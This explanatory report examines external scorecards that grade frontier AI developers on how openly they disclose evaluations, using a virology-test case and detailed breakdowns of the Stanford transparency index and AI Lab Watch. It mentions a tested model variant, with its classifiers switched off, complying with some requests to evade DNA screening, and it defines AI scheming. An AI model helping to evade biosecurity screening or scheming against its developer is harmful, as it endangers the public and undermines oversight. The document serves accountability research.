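# External scorecards that grade how openly frontier AI developers report their evaluations

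## What the scorecards grade and who publishes them

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release and publish some of what they find. Each test, or *evaluation*, measures what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, so that the company can decide how to train it further or whether to release it. *Evaluation disclosure* is what the company tells the public about its evaluations: which ones it ran and how, what they found, who did the work, and what the company decided as a result. Most of it appears in a *system card* (some developers write "model card"), the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

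Since 2023, several outside bodies have graded frontier AI developers on how openly they report their evaluations and on related matters. A *scorecard* is a published assessment in which an outside body grades several developers on common criteria, called *indicators*. One example of an indicator is whether the developer names the outside parties that tested its model. Four scorecards bear on evaluation disclosure. A team from Stanford and other universities compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher working alone, runs AI Lab Watch. The nonprofit SaferAI rates developers' risk management, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index. The four grade different things, so their results are not competing measurements of the same quantity.

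### One virology test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Before the release, SecureBio, a group that assesses AI models for biological misuse, ran several *dangerous capability evaluations* on the model. These evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

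Those two numbers look alarming, and perhaps they should. But on their own they tell an outsider rather little.

An outsider needs to know which tests a developer chose, and preferably which ones it left out. The virology test, for example, measures whether a model knows the right answers, but not whether a person using the model could do the work at a laboratory bench. Measuring that takes a *human uplift trial*, which compares how people perform a task related to causing harm with and without a model's help. Active Site ran one in a wet lab in 2025, and the models did not improve the novices' performance. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' transcripts and reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also reports that newer models give better advice, so the reassuring 2025 result may not apply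 to a model of late 2026.

*Train-test overlap*, the share of a test's questions that also appeared in the model's training data, can also inflate the score on a knowledge test. SecureBio ran an updated version of the virology test, built to resist shortcuts, and the score was again about 61%. This is some evidence that shortcuts did not inflate the original score, but it doesn't show whether overlap did.

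SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers (filters around the model that block dangerous requests) switched off, an unreleased one had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full safeguards that ordinary users meet. The 61% came from an early variant with the classifiers off, but all the variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test. Results varied much more on another test, which asked the model to help evade screening for dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. The early variant without classifiers refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, and the one with no biological safeguards refused nothing.

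*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computation or versions that do not refuse. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on this but kept control of its own methods. Another recent card, described in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), shows how much elicitation can change a score. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October, has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI only loosened the limits on what it will answer. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

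OpenAI also calculates a version of the score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% by this method, and whether it is above or below the test's 80% threshold for concern depends on how refusals are counted. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. Each method is defensible, but a percentage means little to a reader who does not know which method produced it.

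The 61% score looks extraordinary next to the expert baseline, but like a small step up from GPT-6 Astra, which scored about three points lower. Both comparisons are fair, provided the test conditions match. Infobae reports that on 30 October OpenAI corrected a figure in the GPT-6 Astra card for a different biology test. It lowered SecureBio's score for the model from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had web search switched on and the runs for the comparison models did not. The error was small, but an outsider could only hope to catch one like it if the card gave the settings for every model in the comparison.

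SecureBio's work counts as *external testing* because people outside the developer ran tests on the model. In an *independent review*, an outsider checks the developer's own evaluations and the conclusions it drew from them, without necessarily running new tests. In either case, it matters how much the outsiders could see and for how long. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access.

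The decision comes last. A *risk threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which a developer says it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Developers set these thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI does not claim to know what result would have meant Critical on at least one of the newer tests in the system card, an exercise in which the model ran a simulated laboratory over several weeks of work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no threshold yet for a worrying result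 on this exercise.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. Teams of experts worked with the model on two scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The evidence is mixed, and without a cutoff set in advance, outsiders can only accept or reject the company's interpretation.

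### Why anyone wants a grade

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* reduces the outsider's task to asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. This is good advice, but following it takes a lot of work. The evidence on a single virology test is spread over a system card, SecureBio's summary and a longer technical report. System cards are also long. The chapter on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins on page 71. OpenAI alone published at least three cards between early September and mid-November 2026, and revised one of them in that time. Few legislators, journalists or customers will read them all, and fewer could tell whether a given elicitation method was adequate.

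The more serious difficulty is that developers write the cards themselves. The developer also picks most of the tests, sets the thresholds and interprets the results, usually when it wants to sell the model. In June 2025 AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies published results that often looked strong, but usually failed to explain why those results indicated safety. He also thought they elicited too little from their models and shared too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem was. This is one critic's judgement, and it predates every card discussed above, but the unexplained thresholds of 2026 are the same sort of gap.

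Publication at least makes scrutiny possible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts this among its main benefits, since third parties can examine the methods and the science of evaluation can improve. With a scorecard, a few people read the documents closely so that many others can look at a score instead. This works well only if those others know what the score measures.

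### Disclosure, practice and policy

A grade may measure whether information is public, whether the developer's practice is good, or whether its stated policy is good. In the virology case, a disclosure grade would depend on whether the public can find out that the tested variant had its classifiers switched off. A practice grade would depend on whether testing that variant, with that much elicitation, was a sound way to learn about the danger. A policy grade would depend mainly on whether OpenAI's safety framework sets sensible thresholds and commits the company to act on them.

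How openly a developer shares information about risks can differ from how well it assesses them, even within one scorecard. The July 2025 scores of AI Lab Watch (2025) gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and 1% for assessing them, while Google DeepMind got 13% for sharing and 29% for assessment. A company's policy can also differ from both. The company may skimp on tests it promised in its framework, or test carefully without having made any binding commitments there.

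Outsiders who grade a developer's practices mostly grade what is visible. To them, a careful test that the developer keeps private looks the same as one it never ran. A practice grade therefore nearly always partly measures disclosure, and a developer can raise it by publishing more without testing any better. Policies are easier to grade from outside because the text is available to read, but they are also the furthest removed from what happened to any particular model.

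The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states this purpose, but only some of its indicators concern evaluations; others cover training data and how people use the models. AI Lab Watch mainly grades what companies do. In it, Stein-Perlman lists actions he thinks companies should take and uses public information to score companies on them, with 27% of the weight on risk assessment and 8% on sharing information about risks.

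SaferAI is harder to classify from its own description. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes it as rating companies' "risk management practices". But when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, assessed twelve safety frameworks, they looked at what the documents commit each company to do. This grades policy, so a company could score well before testing a single model. The difference between policy and practice matters because, as Stelling and colleagues note, new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a means of holding companies to account.

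The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators: 10 on information sharing, 6 on risk assessment, 4 on safety frameworks, and the rest on current harms, governance and preparation for existential risk. A company's overall letter grade is therefore a poor measure of how openly it reports its evaluations, and its grades for the separate domains are more useful.

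### The four scorecards

| Scorecard | Publisher | First edition | Latest edition found, December 2026 | Developers covered | Form of the score | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, with other universities | October 2023 | December 2025 | 13 | Points out of 100 | The index team, partly from reports that companies submit |
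| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | 2024 | Rebuilt May 2025, current to 13 July 2025 | 7 | Weighted percentage | Stein-Perlman |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | 2024 | December 2025 | 12 | Weighted score on 65 criteria | SaferAI's researchers |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | July 2026 | 9 | Letter grade with a number behind it | A panel of seven outside experts |

Not all of these scorecards come out in separate editions. The Stanford team has published three editions. The first graded ten companies and is described in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third on 9 December 2025. The Future of Life Institute has published four. AI Lab Watch is a website that its author, Stein-Perlman, revises. He had launched it by the middle of May 2024 and redid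 the content from scratch a year later, as he explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). SaferAI's December 2025 entry is the paper by Stelling and colleagues, which covers frameworks that companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul.

The scorecards also cover different companies. IBM has the highest score in the latest Stanford index, at 95 points (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), but is not among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades.

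A grade's age matters more than any of this to someone who wants to use it now. Every scorecard has an *evidence cut-off*, a date after which its graders consider no new information, even if they don't publish that date. The most recent cut-off is 3 June 2026, for the AI Safety Index. GPT-6 Astra came out three months after that and GPT-6.2 Astra more than five months after, so none of the grades in the table takes account of the virology test or of the card that OpenAI published four days after SecureBio's final report.

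## Scoring disclosures item by item: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what an AI company has made public. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that many products are built on. A company's score is its number of yes answers. Of the four scorecards, this one comes closest to measuring disclosure alone. Anyone can also easily add up the questions about evaluations separately.

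### From 100 questions to a score

The index team wrote the current questions between January and March 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* sorts them into three domains: 34 cover the resources that go into a model (mainly data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use. Each question comes with a short definition, notes on what satisfies it, and an example of a good answer. All 100 count equally. This rule dates from the first edition, as a reply to a reader in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* confirms. A company therefore gets as much credit for publishing a change log, which all 13 companies do, as for publishing a risk evaluation, which only four do.

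In late April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and asked them to write reports answering the questions for their flagship models. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. The team then chose six others for their importance and compiled their reports itself from public documents: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, got no score. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

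Each company's flagship was its leading model as of May 2025: o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Grok 3 for xAI. The companies have since replaced all four.

For the six companies that wrote no report, members of the team searched company websites, model cards, code repositories and regulatory filings. The team also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4, which searched separately, using up to ten web searches per question. On an average of 13 questions per company, the agent found relevant material that people had missed, and on 8 it missed material that people had found. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so a person checked everything it found, and only people decided the scores.

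The first edition relied on what the researchers could find in public by 15 September 2023, according to Stanford CRFM. If specialists searching by hand miss information on 13 questions in 100, that edition probably gave some companies too little credit.

Once the reports were ready, two members of the team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Raw agreement overstates reliability on yes-or-no questions, because two people who mostly answer no will often agree by chance. The draft scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two scorers who each said yes at random 31% of the time would agree on about 57% of questions (0.31² + 0.69²). The team's actual agreement is about three quarters of the way from that figure to 100%, which is respectable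 for judgements about company documents. Still, the scorers initially disagreed on about 11 questions per company, so the difference between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 means little.

In August and September the team sent draft scores to every company, including those that had not taken part. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points. Nearly a quarter of the average final score was therefore added after companies had seen their draft scores. This procedure is good for getting as much information as possible published, but it makes the score a poor measure of what an ordinary outsider could have found on the day the model came out.

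Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that did not averaged 25. Some of that gap comes from the reporting method, since a company can put previously unpublished information in its report, but some probably reflects real differences in openness. On six questions about inherently public information, such as whether the company releases its model's weights, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Anthropic is an exception. It wrote no report but responded to its draft, and its final score of 46 is higher than those of four companies that wrote their own.

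### The questions that concern evaluations

Fifteen of the 100 questions concern evaluations. Fourteen make up three groups, on capabilities, risks and *mitigations* (safeguards a developer adds to reduce a risk). The remaining one, on risk thresholds, belongs to a group about how the company releases its model. The table paraphrases each question and shows how many companies earned the point. *Post-training* is the later stage of training, in which the developer shapes how the model behaves.

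| Indicator | What the company must disclose | Companies earning the point (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities taxonomy | Which abilities it specifically optimised for in post-training | 7 |
| Capabilities evaluation | Results of capability tests from before release, published at release | 12 |
| Reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | Code and prompts with which outsiders can repeat those tests | 2 |
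| Train-test overlap | Its own measurement of the overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Risks taxonomy | Which risks it considered during development | 9 |
| Risks evaluation | Results of risk tests from before release, published at release | 4 |
| Reproducibility of risks evaluation | Code and prompts with which outsiders can repeat those tests | 1 |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Which outside bodies evaluated the model before deployment | 2 |
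| External risk evaluation | Which parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Mitigations taxonomy | Which safeguards it added in post-training | 8 |
| Mitigations mapped to risks | Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Mitigations efficacy | Measurements of what those safeguards achieve | 3 |
| Reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Code and prompts with which outsiders can repeat those measurements | 0 |
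| Model theft prevention | Security measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | The levels at which it considers a risk unacceptable, in need of extra screening, or low enough for normal use | 7 |

The index paper states all of these counts except the one for pre-deployment evaluation. The 13 companies earned 21 points on the five risk questions, 19 of them on the other four questions, so pre-deployment evaluation accounts for two. The breakdown by company shows that IBM and Writer earned those two. Oddly, OpenAI and Anthropic earn the point for naming evaluators they contracted but not the one for naming outside bodies that evaluated the model before deployment. This is probably because the full criteria, which the team keeps in a public GitHub repository, require more than the one-line definition does.

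A company earns the point for risk evaluation if it evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes a month later gets no point. The evaluation need not go very deep. IBM earned the same single point that OpenAI and Anthropic got for their risk evaluations by listing seven scores from ATTAQ, a framework for measuring harmful outputs, in categories such as deception (0.87), violence (0.86) and leaks of personal information (0.81). None of the seven comes from a dangerous capability evaluation, and all are for Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship in the index was Granite 3.3.

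To score on reproducibility, a company must release the code and prompts behind a test. The team set this rule in 2025 because earlier editions had no clear standard. The rule is sound because seemingly minor details in how a test is run can change the result a great deal. But a developer may have a decent reason to withhold prompts that test for dangerous capabilities. Prompts about making a pathogen could help an attacker, and once published, they can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. The index gives no partial credit, so a company that withholds hazardous prompts scores zero, just like one that withholds harmless prompts.

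No company earned the point for train-test overlap, which requires the developer to measure the overlap and publish the result. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic example of why this matters. OpenAI had reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and said there was no contamination. Outsiders later showed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 but none of a more recent set, and the simplest explanation is that its training data included the older problems.

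Outsiders caught that case because the problems had dates. They usually have no such clue, and they cannot measure overlap directly without the training data. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that developers should publish overlap statistics, or the training data itself, whenever they report results on public tests. The abstract reports that they found five models for which the developer had published both its method and its statistics, and got new information about three more by asking, so the measurement is feasible. Three of these researchers also work on the index, which added its question on overlap in 2025. The graders are marking companies against their own recommendation, though the argument for it does not depend on who makes it.

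None of the 15 questions covers elicitation. A developer could test only a version of its model that refuses dangerous requests, publish the reassuring result on release day, and earn the point for risk evaluation. No question would give OpenAI credit for saying which of the GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested had their safeguards switched off. The question on thresholds covers only whether a company has published any, so OpenAI would probably not lose points for lacking one for its simulated laboratory exercise.

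### Companies publish results but not the means to check them

Every company but Midjourney disclosed capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what outsiders would need to repeat them. Companies disclosed less about their risk evaluations. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, but only IBM made its risk evaluations reproducible. The same four companies and Amazon named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

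Safeguards follow the same pattern. Most companies described the ones they had added, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well theirs worked, and none of the three did so in a way that an outsider could repeat. This gap is serious because developers that find a dangerous capability often release the model anyway, arguing that its safeguards are good enough. For ten of the 13 companies, the public had no measurements with which to judge such a claim.

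The index team explains the difference between capability and risk disclosures by incentives. A good capability score helps sell a model, while a published risk could help someone suing the company. Incentives plausibly explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it, because OpenAI and Anthropic face much the same commercial and legal pressures as Google, and both earned the risk evaluation point that Google missed. The team attributes much of the variation across the index to the companies' own choices.

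Google declined to disclose information on 30 of the 100 questions and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets about computing power or making it harder for attackers to poison its training data. The reasons the team lists cover data, computing power, model architecture, environmental impact, cost, distribution and downstream effects, but not evaluations. Anthropic gave the same stock answer about proprietary information for 27 questions, so its reasons are no easier to assess.

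### An evaluation-only score

The paper gives each company's percentage for each group of questions, so a reader can work out a separate score for the 14 questions on capabilities, risks and mitigations. OpenAI scored 25% on the four capability questions, 60% on the five risk questions and 80% on the five mitigation questions, which makes 1 + 3 + 4, or 8 out of 14. Google scored 25%, 20% and 40%, which makes 1 + 1 + 2, or 4 out of 14.

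The last column in the table below covers only the nine questions about evaluation results, who produced them, and whether anyone can check them. It leaves out the three taxonomies, the mapping of safeguards to risks, and the question on theft, because a company can answer all five without reporting any test.

| Company | Overall (of 100) | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Evaluation-only (of 14) | Strict version (of 9) |
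|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
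| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures match the paper's question-by-question counts, which also total 21 points for capabilities and 24 for mitigations. For risks, the check is partly circular because one of the counts came from subtraction. One passage of the paper gives overall scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the scores used here, 46 and 31, fit the published average.

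Google scores six points higher than OpenAI overall but only half as much on evaluations. Its lead comes from other areas, including three more points than OpenAI for how it acquired its training data, two more for access to the model, and two more for how it releases the model. On the strict version, Google has one point, for publishing capability results, the same score as xAI. Someone who used the overall scores to judge evaluation disclosure would wrongly rank Google above OpenAI.

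Writer's overall score is also a poor guide to how openly it reports evaluations. It ranks second overall with 72 points, largely because it is open about computing power, usage and business matters, but sixth on evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI are 11 points apart overall but tie on evaluations, where they earn points on the same eight questions.

The evaluation-only score is coarse because it covers only 14 questions. If the scorers' early disagreements were spread evenly across the index, one or two per company would fall among these 14, so a one-point difference means little. The score also does not account for how much each company had to disclose. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and the questions about severe harm are presumably less pressing for a model of that size than for o3 or Claude 4. IBM's score of 12 shows that a company can answer nearly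 all of these questions, but doing so might be harder for a model with dangerous capabilities.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford CRFM lists the 17-point drop first among its key findings. Some companies became less open, but most of what goes into the average also changed, so its rise and fall don't reflect changes in openness alone.

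The questions changed most. Only 9 of the 100 are the same as in 2024, while 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones and 55 are new. Many are deliberately harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even incompletely, so "text generation" could count as one of them. Now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for. In the evaluation questions, the team tightened the standard for reproducibility and added one question on train-test overlap, which no company passes, and two about outside evaluators.

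The Index team has changed how it collects answers twice. In 2023 it searched for all the information itself. In 2024 it scored only companies that wrote reports, which were 14 of the 19 it had approached, according to the Stanford CRFM project repository. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions in those reports. The 2025 edition combines the two methods because fewer companies took part.

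The mix of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22 points, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged in the low sixties. The mean for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, roughly a third of the headline drop. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, but the other seven fell, including Mistral by 37 and Meta by 29. The median of the nine fell more than the mean, from 55 to 41. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of these declines comes from harder questions.

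Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped stating the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These are clear steps backwards, but the team's main examples concern data, computing power and policies on use, and none involves a company that stopped publishing a kind of evaluation result. Readers cannot tell from the index as it stands whether evaluation disclosure got better or worse between 2024 and 2025.

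Another edition with the same 100 questions would help. In the 2025 paper, the team anticipates one in 2026 and expects scores on training data to rise because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. The project's website does not list that edition yet.

### EleutherAI's objection that the index distorts transparency

Shortly after the first edition came out in October 2023, EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models, published a long critique called *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron, who wrote it, acknowledged that they had a stake because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the first edition, or belonged to institutions that had.

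Critics of the index complained mainly that it measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Machine learning researchers normally call a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures, so that others can inspect and repeat the work. EleutherAI calculated that a project could do all this and score as little as 30%. Releasing the training data and the weights was worth 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48%, including half the available points for its methods and basic properties, although OpenAI had published almost nothing technical about it.

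The index team had answered part of this in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, saying that a developer who releases weights scores on six questions, including ones about access, versioning and change logs. EleutherAI clearly had the stronger argument on this point, because it found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing any weights.

How much it matters for evaluations is less clear. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with the equipment can run their own tests, which for some purposes is more useful than a system card. Many researchers will think it backwards that Alibaba, which releases the weights of Qwen 3, scores 26 while OpenAI, which doesn't release those of o3, scores 35. But outsiders can't learn from open weights what the developer tested before release, what it found, or why it went ahead. The developer has to write that down, so a checklist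 of documents is reasonable here.

EleutherAI also found that the graders had wrongly marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers it was trained on, although the paper linked from its documentation gives the answer. More than ten questions made no sense for a free research model, such as those about market sectors or how the company handles user data. The index team replied that a developer could earn the user-data points by stating that it does not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for failing to deny things that they were obviously not doing. Its corrected score for BLOOM-Z was 85%, while the highest official score in that edition was 54%. EleutherAI had an interest in the result, so its score warrants some caution. But missing the paper was a clear mistake, and the AI agent's later discoveries suggest that there were others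 like it.

Another objection concerns the evaluation questions. The index gives one point if a company has evaluated a risk and another if outsiders can reproduce the evaluation. EleutherAI pointed out that these are two levels of one answer, and that splitting them gives the topic extra weight that no one has argued for. The 2025 edition still does this for capabilities, risks and mitigations. A company with no published risk evaluation automatically loses two points, and one that publishes results but keeps its prompts private loses one.

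The main concern in "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" is that companies will focus on raising their scores once the scores become a target. A firm could hire people to write a document for every question, say little of value in any of them, and rise in the ranking. Large companies would benefit because they can afford the staff, and small ones would fall behind.

The results since then support half of this. The gap between company-written and team-written reports and the gains during the response phase both suggest that effort raises scores. Nearly all of IBM's answers in 2025 copy the format of the examples that the team had handed out, but they include information that most companies keep private, such as what its model cost. The prediction about large companies has held up less well. AI21 Labs and Writer, both start-ups, scored 66 and 72, while Google, Amazon and Meta, which could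 easily afford more staff to write documents, scored 41, 39 and 31.

Several later changes address EleutherAI's complaints, though the complaints may not have prompted them. The critique asked the team to publish how much scores changed after companies saw them, and the 2025 paper does. A company that rents computing power and doesn't have the energy figures can now earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. The rule on code and prompts brings the evaluation questions closer to what researchers mean by transparency. Lambert, the critique's first author, was one of the outside reviewers of the 2025 questions.

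The team did not adopt the suggestion to show disagreements between scorers as error bars, and it still publishes scores as single numbers. It also still counts every item equally, so a company gets one point for releasing its model weights and one for publishing its terms of use.

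## Scoring by one analyst's weighted criteria: AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch relies on one analyst, Stein-Perlman, to judge whether a company's test results justify its conclusions about a model's dangers. The Stanford index has no question about this. A yes-or-no checklist can't easily cover it, because someone has to read the company's argument and decide whether it holds.

### From recommended actions to a percentage

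Stein-Perlman explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that he started the site with no funding and no organisation behind it. His criteria are actions he wants companies to take. Each criterion has a score and a weight, and the categories he groups them into also have weights. A weight depends on how much something currently matters for safety and how much the criterion reveals about a company. On AI Lab Watch, he describes the weights and the scores on particular criteria as "largely judgment calls".

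The table shows the scores as of 13 July 2025. *Scheming* means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
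| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

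The overall score is the weighted average of the category scores. For Anthropic:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 ≈ 27.5

The site shows this as 27%. Risk assessment contributes 11.9 of the points, safety research 9.5, and sharing information about risks only 2.8. A company that told the public nothing about risks would lose at most 8 points directly. The criteria within each category are also weighted, so Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment is a weighted average of judgements on individual criteria.

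A commenter on the 2025 announcement asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% means. The most natural reading is that a score is the share of recommended actions, weighted by importance, that Stein-Perlman thinks the company has taken. It isn't the probability that the company will avoid a disaster, and the top-scoring company could still be dangerous.

Another commenter asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they convey a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Habryka, who did some of the design work, said that the numbers help readers find the interesting text, which is usually where companies differ most or score especially high or low. That is probably the best way to use them, since Stein-Perlman endorses his words more than his numbers.

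### What he wants companies to do and publish

Under risk assessment, companies should run evaluations and human uplift trials to find out whether their models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are to having them. They should also prepare to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high. Under information sharing, they should tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities. But Stein-Perlman thinks they should keep some capabilities research private, so he does not always treat more disclosure as better.

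He set out his standards for evaluations in more detail in two posts from autumn 2024. The posts are recommendations that predate the 2025 scorecard, so they show his thinking rather than what earned points. In *What AI companies should do* (2024), he asks companies to run dangerous capability evaluations before deployment, so the results can inform the decision to release. He also asks them to elicit the model's abilities well, publish the tests and results, and give outside evaluators good access.

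*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) recommends that companies test for autonomy, scheming, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and use tests of AI research ability as an early warning. It also recommends that they publish enough for outsiders to run the same tests and compare scores. For an experiment with human participants, the published description should let an outsider more or less replicate the method.

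Elicitation is harder to check from outside, but the post suggests a partial test. The team that runs the specialised evaluations could also run a well-known general one, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. If the team scores well, its prompts and supporting software are probably good enough for the dangerous capability tests too. Stein-Perlman accepts easier tests and weaker elicitation for some models, as long as the company will be doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold.

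The 2024 scorecard had a criterion for giving third parties access to models to test for dangerous capabilities. Under the launch post, a commenter suggested crediting Google DeepMind for sharing a model with the UK's AI Safety Institute before release. Stein-Perlman answered that DeepMind deserved only limited credit, because it had apparently shared only a version with safety training and filters. Testers with that kind of access learn how well the safeguards work, but not much about what the model could do without them.

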